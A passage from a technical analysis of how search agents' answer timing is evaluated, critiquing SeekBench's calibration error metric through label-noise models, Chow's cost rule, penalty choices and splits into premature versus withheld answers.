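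Even with correct labels, CE misses some failures. In *DRNOISE*, some agents retrieved the records that refuted the false document but still relied on the document. If those records were enough to identify the answer, the decision to answer counts as right under CE, even though the agent misused the evidence.

### What random labelling errors do to the score

Even a judge with the right prompt makes some mistakes. We can easily work out how these mistakes affect CE if we simplify the label to "good" or "not good" and assume that each label is wrong with the same probability *e*, independently of everything else.

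The reference policy requires opposite actions in the two cases, so a flipped label always turns a right decision into a wrong one, or the reverse. A turn therefore counts as wrong in two situations. Either the decision was wrong and the label was correct, which has probability CE × (1 − *e*), or the decision was right and the label was flipped, which has probability (1 − CE) × *e*. Adding them gives

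$$\mathrm{CE}_{\text{observed}} = e + (1-2e)\,\mathrm{CE}_{\text{true}}$$

With *e* = 0.1, the results are:

| True CE | Observed CE |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |

A perfect agent appears to decide wrongly at a tenth of its turns. The gap between the agents at 0.20 and 0.30 shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08, so an evaluator needs roughly 1.6 times as many traces to detect it as reliably as before. Collecting more traces doesn't correct the shift, because the average converges to the wrong value.

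Kappa gives a rough idea of *e*. If half of the labels are good, the factor 1 − 2*e* equals kappa. GPT-4.1-mini's kappa of 0.731 would then give an *e* of about 0.13, so even an agent with perfect timing would score about 0.13. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the published kappa covers other kinds of label and the experts make mistakes too.

The formula also slightly overstates the noise, because the first turn is always in state 0 and needs no judge. In the timely trace (states 0 and 2), only the second label can be wrong, so the expected error at *e* = 0.1 is 0.05.

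One-sided errors cause more trouble. Suppose the judge never misses good evidence but mistakes poor evidence for good 20% of the time, an error that SeekBench's prompt encourages. An agent with perfect timing that needs one search still has an expected error of 0. If it needs four searches, its states are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 2. Three of the poor labels can flip, so the expected error is 3 × 0.2 / 5 = 0.12. Perfect timing therefore scores worse on harder questions, and a comparison between agents can be wrong if one needs more searches than the other.

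If the errors are roughly symmetric, an evaluator can undo the distortion by solving the formula for the true value:

$$\mathrm{CE}_{\text{true}} = \frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{observed}} - e}{1-2e}$$

With *e* = 0.1, the correction then turns an observed 0.34 back into 0.30. It requires an estimate of *e* from turns that people have labelled while seeing the full question and all the evidence. With 200 such turns and an *e* near 0.1, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.02. The sample should include every agent under comparison, and the evaluator should count the two kinds of error separately. If the two error rates differ much from each other, or differ between agents, it is better to fix the judge than to correct the score.

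## Choosing the rule the agent is judged against

Even perfect labels only describe the evidence, so a reference policy is needed to specify what the agent should have done with it. SeekBench's policy is to answer if and only if the evidence is good. Shao and colleagues justify this only by saying that it "maximizes expected accuracy while minimizing wasted effort". Whether that is true depends on how often the agent is right, how bad a wrong answer is and how much effort another search takes.

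### Chow's rule

The usual way to choose between answering and abstaining is Chow's rule. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits the cost model behind the rule to a 1970 paper by Chow, while Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, cite Chow's 1957 paper on character recognition.

Say a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs *c* points and abstaining earns nothing. If the agent has a chance *p* of being right, answering earns on average

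$$p - (1-p)\,c$$

This is zero or more when

$$p \ge \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With no penalty, the agent should answer if it has any chance of being right. With a penalty of 1 it needs a 50% chance, and with a penalty of 9 it needs 90%. Equivalently, an answer with chance *p* of being right is worth giving as long as the penalty is no more than *p*/(1 − *p*). If the agent is 80% likely to be right, it should answer unless the penalty for a mistake is more than four times the reward for a right answer.

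Estienne and colleagues' rule is to accept an answer if its expected cost is no higher than the cost of rejecting it. They want the rejection cost to be chosen to suit the application. When nobody has chosen one, they propose using a score that averages over many possible values.

### The penalties at which SeekBench's policy is optimal

Shao and colleagues report that when their agents trained by reinforcement learning answered, they were right 31.6% of the time with good evidence and 8.4% of the time without supporting evidence. The table shows what an average answer would earn at different penalties.

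| Penalty *c* | Chance needed | Answer with good evidence | Answer without support | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.32 | +0.08 | Always answer |
| 0.05 | 5% | +0.28 | +0.04 | Always answer |
| 0.25 | 20% | +0.15 | −0.15 | Answer only with good evidence |
| 1 | 50% | −0.37 | −0.83 | Never answer |

Answering with good evidence raises the expected score if *c* is below 0.316/0.684, or about 0.46. Answering without support raises it only if *c* is below 0.084/0.916, or about 0.09. SeekBench's policy is therefore optimal for these agents only when the penalty for a wrong answer is between 0.09 and 0.46 times the reward for a right one.

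Plain accuracy scoring doesn't penalize wrong answers, so with that rule these agents should answer every question before they finish. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, they should never answer, even with good evidence. CE would then count a mistake at every turn where they have good evidence but don't answer.

The range is probably narrower than this, because the policy also forbids answering on partial evidence (state 1). Shao and colleagues found that accuracy improves with the evidence state, so answers on partial evidence were presumably right more than 8.4% of the time. If they were right 20% of the time, answering would be worthwhile for penalties up to 0.25, and the policy would be optimal only for penalties from 0.25 to 0.46.

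The range also depends on the agents and the questions. For a better agent that is right 90% of the time with good evidence and 20% without it, the policy would be optimal for penalties from 0.25 to 9, which covers many more uses.

The filters Shao and colleagues applied to SeekBench's questions removed correct answers that had no support, so the 8.4% for unsupported answers is probably too low for ordinary questions. The 31.6% may also be too low if the judge labelled evidence as good when it answered only one step of the question.

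When Zhang and colleagues forced Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer after five useless search results, it was right 40% of the time, so answering would score better on average than abstaining at any penalty below 0.67. The questions were different, but these unsupported answers were correct more often than the supported answers of SeekBench's agents.

### Why an average is not enough

Chow's rule applies to each answer, so some answers can be worth giving even when the average chance of being right is low. Suppose half of an agent's well-supported answers have a 60% chance of being right and the other half about 3%. The average is still 31.6%, and judged by that alone, the agent should never answer at a penalty of 1. But if it can tell the two groups apart, it should give the answers in the better half and earn an average of 0.2 points on each.

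Estimates of the chance can also be wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule then no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of data. An evaluator could similarly estimate accuracy for each type of question instead of using one figure for all of them.

The 31.6% covers only answers that the agents chose to give. At turns with good evidence, ASearcher and DeepResearcher answered about a fifth of the time, and Search-R1 only 8.5% of the time. These figures don't measure how accurate the agents would have been at the turns with good evidence where they didn't answer. To find out, the evaluator can force an answer at every turn with good evidence, record it, and let the original run continue.

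### What another search is worth

Chow's rule compares answering with giving up, but an agent can also keep searching until its budget runs out. Lin and colleagues make a similar point about agents in general, arguing that during a run it matters more whether acting differently now would change the outcome than how likely the run is to fail.

Take an agent with no support for its answer and no penalty for mistakes. Answering now earns 0.084 on average. Suppose another search costs *k* points and has a chance *q* of finding good evidence, which would raise the agent's accuracy to 31.6%. The expected gain from searching first is

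$$q\,(0.316 - 0.084) - k = 0.232\,q - k$$

If *q* is one half, searching is worthwhile as long as the penalty for it is less than 0.116 of the credit for a right answer. So even under plain accuracy scoring, where the agent should eventually guess, it should usually search first, as SeekBench's policy prescribes for that turn.

An agent that has run out of searches and faces no penalty should guess, but CE wrongly counts the guess as premature. A policy based on costs has to depend on the number of searches left as well as on the evidence state. Telling the agent to answer in every state wouldn't solve the problem, because every search would then count as a mistake.

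More searching soon stops helping, as it did for o4-mini in the test by Xie and colleagues. Accuracy in the table is the average of the rate of right answers on answerable questions and the rate of abstentions on unanswerable ones.

| Limit on search turns | Accuracy | Tokens per correct response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4% | 722 |
| 1 | 59.9% | 3,527 |
| 3 | 60.9% | 4,661 |
| 7 | 60.7% | 6,510 |
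| 19 | 60.1% | 9,120 |

Raising the limit from 3 to 19 nearly doubled the cost of a correct response and slightly lowered accuracy.

Across nine models, access to search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the rate of correct abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. If we count both kinds of success equally and ignore the cost of searching, search helps as long as fewer than about two thirds of the questions are unanswerable. Few real services would get a higher share of unanswerable questions than that, but a test set could have one.

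The cost column depends on assumed prices. Xie and colleagues count each search as 500 output tokens and each input token as a quarter of an output token. At the prices they cite, $0.60 per million output tokens and $5 per thousand searches, one search costs as much as about 8,300 output tokens, so their measure greatly understates the cost of searching.

Xie and colleagues also compared the number of searches models made with the minimum needed. To find the minimum, they took runs that ended correctly, cut them off after fewer searches and asked for an answer. Six models averaged 0.62 searches per question, about 70% more than the 0.36 they needed.

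This comparison amounts to a different reference policy: stop at the first point where the response would be correct. It doesn't need evidence labels, but no agent could follow it, because an agent doesn't know when its answer is correct. An agent that checked a lucky guess would also count as stopping too late. It would be an unfair reference policy for CE, but it's useful for estimating how much money better stopping could save.

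Xie and colleagues argue that there is no universal threshold for too much searching. In casual conversation a quick answer matters most, so stopping early is fine. Business research calls for a moderate number of searches, and a medical question may justify many more if they make an error less likely. Legal research aims to be exhaustive, so over-searching hardly applies. A legal agent that finds one clear precedent and keeps looking for contrary rulings is working correctly. But if the first precedent was labeled "good", SeekBench's policy would count each of those extra searches as a mistake.

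### Asking the user

Sometimes no search can settle the question. One of Xie and colleagues' examples is "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state. An agent could find excellent evidence for both Tbilisi and Atlanta and still not know which answer the user wants, so the sensible action is to ask the user.

*When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests this with DiscoBench, a benchmark of 211 multi-step questions, mostly in Chinese. One to three steps in each question are ambiguous, for example because a description fits several people or the question doesn't specify which version of a ranking to use. At each step the agent can search, ask the user or answer. A language model plays the user and gives a prepared clue when the agent asks for one.

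Tao and colleagues compared what nine models did on a common set of 146 ambiguous steps:

| Behaviour | Share of steps passed |
|---|---|
| Searched, then asked | 93.4% |
| Guessed directly | 56.5% |
| Searched heavily, then guessed | 51.9% |

The agents chose for themselves whether to search, ask or guess, so the differences in results aren't purely the effect of those choices. Heavy searching may have been more common on harder steps, which would explain why it did worse than guessing. Asking worked so well partly because the clues were written to resolve the ambiguity, whereas real users may be vague, impatient or absent. Still, the gap between asking and guessing was large for every model.

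If we take the figures at face value, asking instead of guessing raises the chance of success by 37 percentage points. With no penalty for mistakes, asking is better as long as the interruption subtracts less than 0.37 of the value of a right answer. With a penalty of 1 per mistake, that limit doubles to 0.74, because asking also prevents wrong answers.

Agents rarely asked for enough clarification. The questions contained 2.2 ambiguities on average, but without a hint in the prompt, no model asked for clarification more than 0.84 times per question. A hint that the question might be ambiguous raised average accuracy across ten models from 28.6% to 33.7%. But asking more didn't always help. Claude Opus 4.7 asked almost twice as often with the hint, and its accuracy fell from 39.8% to 38.9%.

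CE can't give an agent credit for asking the user a good clarifying question, because it only distinguishes answering from not answering. When the evidence is ambiguous, asking the user, repeating a useless search and giving up all count as correct. This problem doesn't appear in SeekBench because Shao and colleagues removed ambiguous questions.

An evaluator who puts such questions back should treat the user's reply as evidence. Suppose the agent searches, finds both capitals, asks which Georgia the user means, and answers "Tbilisi" after the reply. The states before its three actions are 0, 1 and 2, so its error is 0. If the judge is given only the search results, the last state remains 1, the answer counts as premature, and the error is 1/3. To give credit for asking, the policy must also specify the right action in each situation (search, ask, answer or give up) and count any other action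 as wrong.

### The same charge for both mistakes

Calibration error (CE) counts one wrong turn each time the agent gives an unsupported answer and each time it holds back when the evidence is good. Counting the two errors equally implies a particular penalty for wrong answers, even though it looks neutral.

We can use SeekBench's accuracy figures to calculate how many points an agent loses if, at its last chance to answer, it gives an unsupported answer or withholds a supported one. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *c* points, and abstaining scores zero. Unsupported answers are correct 8.4% of the time, so giving one scores on average 0.916*c* − 0.084 points less than abstaining. Answers with good evidence are correct 31.6% of the time, so withholding one loses an average of 0.316 − 0.684*c* points.

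| Penalty *c* | Loss from an unsupported answer | Loss from withholding a supported answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.145 | 0.145 |
| 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.04 |

The unsupported answer and withholding cause equal losses only at a penalty of 0.25. At 0.40, the loss from the unsupported answer is almost seven times the loss from withholding, while at 0.10 withholding causes the far larger loss.

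For the better agent described earlier, which is right 90% of the time with good evidence and 20% of the time without it, the losses are equal at a penalty of about 1.2. Making the losses equal therefore requires a different penalty for each agent, which is awkward when the score is meant to compare them.

The deduction for a late answer is even harder to justify. An agent that searches once more and then gives the same supported answer has wasted only one search. For that to be as bad as an unsupported answer at a penalty of 0.25, each search would have to take away 0.145 points, so seven searches would cancel everything a right answer earns. For most purposes, an ordinary web search warrants a much smaller deduction.

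Someone who runs a general benchmark could still defend equal penalties, because they don't know where people will use the agents and any other weights would be arbitrary too. A company that runs a quick lookup service might also accept equal penalties if its users leave when they get no answer or a slow one.

Someone who deploys an agent for medical or safety questions should reject them. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts an invented expansion of an acronym with a false claim about how much weight an elevator can carry. It also notes that OpenAI's own guidance only ranks the outcomes, from a correct answer to no answer to a wrong answer. This ranking implies a penalty greater than zero for wrong answers but doesn't set its size.

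An evaluator who knows the costs can build them into the score by giving the two terms of CE different weights:

$$\mathrm{CE}_w = w_1\,P(\text{answer},\, E<2) + w_2\,P(\text{no answer},\, E=2)$$

Setting both weights to 1 gives the original CE. Evaluators should fix the weights before they see the results, because afterwards they could easily pick weights that favour the agent they prefer.

### Stating the penalty in advance

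An agent can't adapt to a penalty it doesn't know about, and most benchmarks don't penalize wrong answers at all. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as either right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". This grading is Chow's rule with *c* = 0, so abstaining is never the best response.

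Kalai and colleagues argue that this is one reason why models keep making things up. Developers choose between models and training methods by their benchmark scores, and a model that admits uncertainty scores lower than an otherwise identical one that guesses. They add that access to search doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still raises the expected score when a search fails to settle the question.

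Their 2026 paper shows how this can discourage a useful fix. They had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer 4,326 factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. In one condition, each model answered every question twice, independently, and abstained if it found the two answers inconsistent. This reduced both wrong and right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

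"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025) proposes putting the scoring rule in the question. The prompt would include a threshold *t* and an instruction to answer only if more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. This is Chow's rule with the threshold chosen first and the penalty derived from it. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. For 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3, so that figure needs correcting before the prompt is reused.

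Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty for a wrong answer would reflect real harm, but harm varies too much between uses for this to be practical. They think even an arbitrary threshold is fair if the model is told what it is. A single model could then do well at every threshold by changing how often it answers. If the threshold isn't stated, no imperfect model can be best in general, since higher penalties favor models that answer less often.

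The proposal also applies to CE. An agent trained on exact match learns to guess because wrong answers carry no penalty, and guessing worsens its CE. To test whether the agent can follow the reference policy, the evaluator should put the policy in the prompt, along with the penalty for a wrong answer, the cost of a search and whether the agent may ask the user. Running the same questions at several penalties shows whether the agent adapts. If it gives as many unsupported answers at a penalty of 9 as at 0, it is ignoring the penalty, even if its CE happens to be low at one of those penalties.

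## Separating premature answers from withheld ones

Whatever the penalty for a wrong answer, an evaluator needs to know whether an agent tends to answer prematurely or withhold answers. CE adds the two mistakes together, and SeekBench's results show how much information this can lose.

### SeekBench's results

Shao and colleagues compared six agents on seven question sets. All six agents are based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. "Base" is the model itself, "Few-shot" is the same model with a few worked examples in its prompt, and the other four are search agents trained by reinforcement learning (RL). Three of the question sets are single-step (NQ, TriviaQA and PopQA), and four are multi-step (HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle).

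| Agent | Overconfident answering | Overcautious abstention | CE | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.631 | 0.030 | 0.329 | 33.5% |
| Few-shot | 0.511 | 0.024 | 0.317 | 36.0% |
| DeepResearcher | 0.461 | 0.048 | 0.309 | 36.0% |
| ReSearch | 0.406 | 0.047 | 0.305 | 38.3% |
| ASearcher | 0.343 | 0.044 | 0.302 | 39.8% |
| Search-R1 | 0.226 | 0.187 | 0.319 | 39.3% |
| RL-trained average | 0.353 | 0.085 | 0.309 | 38.3% |

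The first column is the share of traces in which the agent never had good evidence but answered anyway. The second is the share in which it had good evidence at some point but never answered. The average F1 in the last row is the unweighted mean of the four RL-trained agents' scores. The other averages are as published and differ slightly from unweighted means, probably because the agents contributed different numbers of traces.

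These figures come from the September 2025 version of the paper. Its text gives DeepResearcher a CE of 0.305, but its table gives 0.309, which fits the published average better. All six agents are small by current standards, so these values are not reliable estimates for today's frontier agents.

### Nearly equal scores, opposite faults

Few-shot and Search-R1 have nearly the same CE (0.317 and 0.319), so CE gives almost no basis for choosing between them. But out of 100 questions, Few-shot answers 51 without ever having good evidence and withholds 2 answers despite having it, while Search-R1 answers 23 without good evidence and withholds 19 despite having it.

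Which of the two is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If we use the earlier accuracy rates for both agents (31.6% with good evidence, 8.4% without it), we can work out how many points each loses per 100 questions compared with following the reference policy:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Few-shot loses | Search-R1 loses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| 0.40 | 14.5 | 7.2 |

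The losses are equal at a penalty of about 0.20. Below that Few-shot is the better choice, and above it Search-R1 is.

Stronger agents can differ in the same way. Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *DOGBENCH*, tested whether agents know when a software project's documentation needs an update. The agent gets a code change or a reported gap in the documentation, and it must either edit the documentation or leave it alone. On the 117 test cases, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 made exactly the same number of right decisions:

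| Agent | Right decisions | Needed updates it missed | Edits where none was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95 of 117 | 4 of 82 | 18 of 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95 of 117 | 17 of 82 | 5 of 35 |

Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's 18 edits may have been justified. Liu and colleagues labelled some cases "no update needed" only because they found no related documentation change within 90 days, and the maintainers may have forgotten to make one. Even so, maintainers with few reviewers would probably prefer Claude Opus 4.8, and those with badly outdated documentation would prefer GPT-5.6 Sol.

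A high rate of withheld answers can have causes other than caution. Search-R1's 19 unanswered questions could include explicit refusals, runs that used up their searches, and answers in a format that the scoring program couldn't read. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) uses a scorer that records abstentions separately from output it can't parse. Evaluators of search agents should do the same, since a formatting bug is much easier to fix than a reluctance to answer.

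### Why the two rates don't add up to CE

Base's two rates add up to 0.661, about twice its CE of 0.329. ASearcher's add up to 0.387, much closer to its CE of 0.302. The sums don't match CE because the first two columns count traces, while CE counts turns. A premature answer adds one trace to the overconfident column, but only one wrong turn to CE.

Late answering also raises CE without affecting either column. In the four traces worked by hand earlier, one agent answered prematurely and one withheld its answer, so both rates are 0.25, and they happen to add up to the CE of 0.50. If the late trace had contained four more needless searches, its error would have risen from 2/4 to 6/8 and the CE to 0.56, but both rates would have stayed at 0.25.

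Real agents can keep searching long after they find the answer. *KARL* (2026) includes a trace in which a search agent trained by RL identified the correct answer at step 7 and then ran more than ten further searches. If the evidence was good from that point, and each step was one search, ten extra searches would give an error of 10/18, or 0.56. The trace would count as neither overconfident nor overcautious.

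*KARL* suggests that some of this searching verifies that the agent's candidate answer meets every condition in the question. If the evidence didn't yet cover all the conditions, those searches were right under the reference policy. In other traces, the same agent answered on partial evidence, and in one it stopped after 13 queries without giving an answer. An evaluator who had only the average number of searches couldn't tell these cases apart.

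An evaluator can get parts that do add up to CE by classifying each wrong turn as a premature answer, a delay before a supported answer, or a turn with good evidence in a trace that never gets an answer. Dividing each count by the length of its trace and averaging over all traces gives one number for each type. For the four traces, these are 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, which add up to 0.50. This takes no extra labelling. The trace rates are still worth reporting because "23 of 100 questions" is easier to understand than a share of turns.

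### Why CE barely moved

Overconfident answering fell from 0.631 for Base to an average of 0.353 for the RL-trained agents, while overcautious abstention rose from 0.030 to 0.085. Calibration error fell only from 0.329 to 0.309. A reader who saw only calibration error would conclude that RL training changed little, although the agents gave 28 fewer premature answers per 100 questions.

CE mostly measures turns where an agent kept searching despite having good evidence, mainly because an agent can answer prematurely only once per trace but can hold back at many turns. The RL-trained agents answered at only 8.5% to 21% of the turns where they had good evidence. For every well-timed answer, ASearcher wrongly held back about four times and Search-R1 about eleven times.

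We can estimate how much premature and withheld answers offset each other. SeekBench's traces average about ten steps, or roughly four turns. If a premature answer adds 1/4 to its trace's error, 28 fewer premature answers per 100 traces should lower CE by about 0.07. CE fell by only 0.02, so withheld answers must have added about 0.05.

If Shao and colleagues' code divides by steps instead of turns, the expected drop is only 0.028, and holding back added less than 0.01. The low answer rates make division by steps quite plausible. An agent that answers at a fifth of its good-evidence turns has five such turns per answer, which is hard to fit into traces with four turns. Both estimates assume that Base's traces are as long as those of the RL-trained agents. Only a count of the wrong turns by type would show how much holding back increased.

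Shao and colleagues also found that the RL-trained agents had lower answer rates than the untrained models in every evidence state, and suggest that training made the agents more selective about when to answer. But longer searching also lowers the answer rate, because each extra search adds a turn without an answer. If two agents both answer every question, one on the tenth turn and the other on the third, their overall answer rates are 10% and 33%.

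### What the 76.5% figure refers to

In an appendix, Shao and colleagues report that RL-trained agents answered overconfidently "in 76.5% of trajectories before reaching sufficient evidence". This is more than twice the 35.3% in the results table. It is also higher than Base's 63.1%, although the same passage describes the RL-trained agents as slightly better. Shao and colleagues don't explain what the 76.5% is a share of.

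If the table is right, the 76.5% figure can't be a share of all traces. It is also unlikely to be the share of *answers* that were premature, because the agents would then have answered only 46% of the questions (0.353/0.765). Since their F1 averaged 38% over all questions, those answers would have needed an average F1 of 83%, yet only 31.6% of their answers were right even with good evidence.

More likely, the agents never reached good evidence in 46% of traces and answered in 76.5% of those traces. If so, they answered 81% of all questions with an average F1 of about 48%. That is still high compared with the accuracy figures, but much less strange. This reading also fits the plot that accompanies the figure, which separates traces with good evidence from traces without it.

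Later readers can't easily notice the problem. Liu and colleagues cite SeekBench as finding premature answers in 76.5% of "the evaluated trajectories", which most people would take to mean all of them. The table's figure for all trajectories is 35.3%. Anyone citing the 76.5% should say that it is probably the rate among traces that never reached good evidence, or leave it out.

*FORT-Searcher* (2026), which constructs training tasks for search agents, reports a related measure, the share of all *successful* traces in which the model names the correct answer before that answer first appears in the retrieved text. The paper states the denominator, but the measure leaves out wrong guesses, so it is too narrow to serve as a rate of premature answering.

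### Did reinforcement learning improve the timing?

Shao and colleagues conclude that RL training improves calibration. All four RL-trained agents gave fewer premature answers than Base and Few-shot, and had a lower CE than Base. But their average CE was only 0.020 lower than Base's, and adding examples to the prompt lowered CE by 0.012 without training. Search-R1 had a slightly higher CE than Few-shot.

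The drop in premature answers is much larger, but it has two possible causes. An agent can learn to withhold answers when its evidence is poor, or it can learn to search better, so that it has poor evidence less often. Only the first is an improvement in judgment. Both lower the overconfident rate, because that rate is the share of traces without good evidence multiplied by how often the agent answers in them.

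If the likelier reading of the 76.5% is correct, better searching accounts for much of the drop in the overconfident rate. Base answered prematurely in 63% of its traces, so it lacked good evidence in at least that many. The RL-trained agents lacked it in 46%. Even if they had answered every one of those questions, the overconfident rate would have fallen from 63% to 46%, which is 17 of the 28 percentage points.

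The RL-trained agents answered in 76.5% of the traces where they had no good evidence. For Base, the published rates only narrow this figure to between 65% and 100%, so training could have made the agents more or less likely to hold back in such cases.

The differences between the RL-trained agents also suggest that search skill matters. ASearcher was the best at getting from poor evidence to good evidence, and DeepResearcher was the worst. ASearcher also had a lower overconfident rate than DeepResearcher (0.343 against 0.461). Search-R1 is the exception, with the lowest overconfident rate and by far the highest overcautious rate, so it does seem more reluctant to answer.

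Yang and colleagues gave three agents search results with different numbers of "echoes", documents that repeat a claim. With one echo, the agents reached the primary evidence in 53–72% of traces, depending on the agent. With eight, they reached it in 20–31%, because the echoes filled the top results and the agents stopped searching early. Yang and colleagues conclude that the agents weigh evidence well once they have it, and that most of their failures come from not reaching it. Because search results can strongly affect when an agent stops searching, an overconfident rate measured with one search tool may not carry over to another.

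Their training experiment is harder to reconcile with the claim that RL improves calibration, because Search-R1's method made the model abstain much less often on questions whose evidence they had deleted. In SeekBench, Search-R1 withholds answers more often than any other agent. Both results can be right, because Shao and colleagues removed unanswerable questions from their test sets. But a deployed agent needs to abstain on those questions, and the training made the model worse at doing so.

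The most direct test of timing is whether agents answer sooner once they have good evidence. Shao and colleagues plotted the share of traces with an answer at each turn, separately for traces with and without good evidence. The two curves were close together for Base and Few-shot, so these agents answered at about the same time with or without good evidence. The RL-trained agents did only marginally better.

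The rise in overcautious abstention doesn't generalize to all RL training either, because most of it comes from Search-R1. The other three agents average only 0.046, compared with 0.030 for Base. Those three may also have withheld more answers because they found good evidence more often and so had more answers to withhold.

An improvement is more convincing when both faults become rarer. *Search Wisely* (2025) compared Search-R1 training on the smaller Qwen2.5-3B with a version that also took the model's confidence into account. The second version reduced the rate of unnecessary searching from 21.1% to 19.9% and the rate of searching too little from 42.0% to 34.7%. Most of the improvement was in searching too little, but it didn't come with more unnecessary searches.

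On the evidence from SeekBench, RL training made agents answer prematurely less often on answerable questions, probably at least partly because they searched better. There is only weak evidence that the training improved their judgment of when to answer.

### How certain the differences are

Shao and colleagues show 95% confidence intervals in their plots of reasoning quality but not in their calibration tables. The six CE values lie within 0.027 of each other, so readers need the intervals to judge whether the differences are more than noise.

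If the 28,493 traces are evenly divided, each agent has about 4,700. If we also assume that the errors of individual traces have a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between two agents' CEs has a 95% margin of roughly ±0.012. The gap of 0.020 between Base and the RL-trained average is therefore probably real, but the order of ASearcher (0.302), ReSearch (0.305) and DeepResearcher (0.309) could easily be due to chance. The trace rates differ by much more. Few-shot and Search-R1 differ by 0.285 in their rates of overconfident answering, where the margin is at most ±0.02.

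An evaluator with access to the traces can improve on this by resampling. They draw questions at random with replacement, recompute the CE difference between the two agents on the drawn questions, and repeat a few thousand times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results. Drawing whole questions keeps both agents' traces on the same question together, which usually makes the interval narrower.

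These intervals only account for uncertainty from the choice of questions. Labelling errors can shift all the values, and another training run can produce a different agent, as happened in Yang and colleagues' three runs. SeekBench has one result for each RL-trained agent, so even a narrow interval would describe that agent and not the training method.

### Making the same split for stated confidence

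ECE hides the direction of errors too. It treats an agent that is 90% confident and 75% accurate the same as one that is 60% confident and 75% accurate. To separate the two, the evaluator adds up the bins where confidence is too high and the bins where it is too low:

$$\mathrm{Over} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\max\bigl(0,\ \mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr)$$

$$\mathrm{Under} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\max\bigl(0,\ \mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr)$$

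The two parts, Under and Over, add up to the ECE. In the opening example with 20 answers, the lower bin contributes an Under of 0.08 and the upper bin an Over of 0.09.

A simpler measure is average confidence minus accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) uses it because ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Across eleven models and several question sets, average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, so the models were overconfident by 9 percentage points on average.

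This difference equals Over minus Under, so opposite errors cancel. In the example, the average confidence is 0.66 and the accuracy is 0.65, a difference of just 0.01, although both bins are badly off. Michael and colleagues' data contain a similar case. Models guessed a person's age at death and stated their confidence that the guess was within a given number of years. For a margin of one year, the models were 34.2% confident on average, but the true probability was 9.6%. For a margin of twenty years, they were 80.5% confident on average, but the true probability was 92.0%.

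Neither number is enough alone, but together they give the full split:

$$\mathrm{Over} = \frac{\mathrm{ECE} + (\mathrm{conf} - \mathrm{acc})}{2} \qquad \mathrm{Under} = \frac{\mathrm{ECE} - (\mathrm{conf} - \mathrm{acc})}{2}$$

Here conf and acc are the averages over all answers. The formula is useful for published results because many papers report ECE, average confidence and accuracy but not the split. As with Few-shot and Search-R1, nearly equal scores come from different behaviour on the age-at-death questions, where DeepSeek-R1 has an ECE of 0.031 and OpenAI's o3 has 0.029. DeepSeek-R1's average confidence was 57.2% and its accuracy was 54.4%, so nearly all of its error is overconfidence. For o3 the figures were 54.1% and 54.2%, so its error is split almost evenly between overconfidence and underconfidence.

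Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) prove in *V-ECE* that the split is also exact without bins, for a model that predicts one of two classes and never gives exactly 50%. However, they define overconfidence differently, as giving too high a probability to the class the model *favours*. If the two classes are "my answer is right" and "my answer is wrong", an agent that is 30% confident in its answer favours "wrong" at 70%. If half of such answers are right, the agent is underconfident in its answer but overconfident in the favoured class. By their definition, the whole 0.17 in the earlier example is overconfidence. An evaluator who uses their code on stated confidence should check which definition applies to values below 50%.

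Berta and colleagues also address a bias in the binned estimate. Even a perfectly calibrated model gets an ECE above zero, because chance moves the accuracy in each bin above or below the average confidence. In the split, this noise appears as both overconfidence and underconfidence, and could be mistaken for real errors in both directions.

Their method instead learns a correction to the model's probabilities on one part of the data and measures how much the correction helps on the rest. A poor correction makes the error estimate too low on average. They tested the method on artificial data with a known true error. It correctly found no underconfidence when the model was purely overconfident, and an even split between overconfidence and underconfidence when the errors were mixed.

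## Breaking the average down by question, task and stage

Separate rates for premature and withheld answers are still averages over all the questions, so they can look good even when an agent fails badly on one subject, one kind of task or one stage of its runs. In ECE, such failures can disappear because opposite errors cancel. Errors can't cancel in CE, but many good results can outweigh a small group of bad ones.

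### How opposite errors cancel in ECE

Suppose an agent answers 100 history questions and 100 chemistry questions, and states 70% confidence every time.

| Subject | Answers | Stated confidence | Share correct | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 100 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Chemistry | 100 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Both together | 200 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |

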